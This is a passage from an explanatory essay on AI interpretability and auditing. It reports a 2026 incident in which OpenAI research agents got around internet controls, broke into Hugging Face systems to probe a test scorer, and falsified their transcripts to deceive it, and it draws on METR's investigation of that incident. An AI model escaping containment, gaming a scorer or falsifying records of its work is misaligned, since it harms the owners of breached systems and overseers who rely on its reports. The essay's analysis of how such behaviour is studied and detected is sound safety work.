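Prediction is the weakest of the three. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by talking to a model they had trained for another purpose, and the explanation came afterwards. That explanation has since helped them recognise the same effect in other models. Betley and colleagues say many aspects of the effect remain unresolved, and the field needs a science that can predict when training will have such effects.

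### Reconstructing the agents' reasons

A more serious case of unexpected behaviour occurred in July 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

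For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their two main sources were both text: over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for each other on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their chains of thought.

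From these, the investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They soon worked out how to generate the secret code that would count as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check. This false belief, which appears in what the agents wrote, explains why they kept going once they had the code. Someone who saw only their actions would have had difficulty explaining why they continued.

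A chain of thought can leave out what influenced a model, as the experiments with hints showed. The chains of thought are probably more reliable here, because hundreds of agents had to share plans in writing over several days, and their actions matched what they wrote. But the agents also tried to falsify their transcripts to deceive the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

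The data also left out a small fraction of the agents' activity, and the investigators don't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 passages of original reasoning, so outsiders can't check most of the evidence. But METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in its report.

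The transcripts also can't show where the willingness to cheat came from. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. This is a plausible explanation of how the behaviour arose, but it doesn't identify what in the weights makes an agent cheat, or whether later training has removed it.

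### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to fully explain what happens inside models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this "ambitious" interpretability and contrasts it with a "pragmatic" kind, which works on particular safety tasks and judges methods by how well they perform on those tasks.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability research in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He argued that AI could become extremely powerful within a few years, and that people shouldn't remain ignorant of how it works when that happens. AuditBench suggests there was still far to go in early 2026, since tools that used activations often failed to find even planted faults. But it tested those tools with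 a fairly weak auditor, so it doesn't rule out reaching the goal.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue the opposite in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also from 2025. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, that people understand without tracing every part. They make a version of the compression argument, and say that the search for mechanisms has produced little of practical use. They would rather start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations and work downwards.

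The probe results partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott, because a linear probe starts from a whole pattern of activations rather than its parts. The persona features fit their view less well, because they came from a sparse autoencoder, which does start from the parts. Wang and colleagues say the autoencoder helped them make progress more quickly than simpler approaches. But a list of ten features that influence misconduct is still far from the full account that Hendrycks and Hiscott consider out of reach.

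Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind comparison, takes a position between the two. He and his colleagues doubt that a model contains a single true set of concepts. They think an approximate understanding could still be enough to work out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, or to find the cause of a strange failure. They also propose a test of progress. A method that will eventually help with hard problems should already let people do something better than they could without it.

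This test protects researchers from fooling themselves, but it could also lead them to reject a method too early. A technique might be worse than a linear probe at every task that people can now score and still be the only way to find problems they can't yet describe. Smith and colleagues accept that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, so they want further work on autoencoders to focus on why autoencoders fail.

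The disagreement matters most when an audit finds nothing, because no single observation can show that a model has no faults. A single good clue can be enough to show that a fault exists, since an auditor who suspects a hidden loyalty to Russia can check by asking the model about Russian policy. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of such faults, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With a success rate of 22%, the average for the benchmark's hardest group of models, it would fall only to about 8%.

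Even these figures apply only to the kinds of fault that an auditor has a fair chance of finding. The detection rate could be much lower for faults unlike any that people have planted, and nobody can measure it without examples. Partial understanding can therefore help builders find bad mechanisms, but it can't rule them out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. A company would be showing this false confidence if it treated a clean audit as proof of safety.
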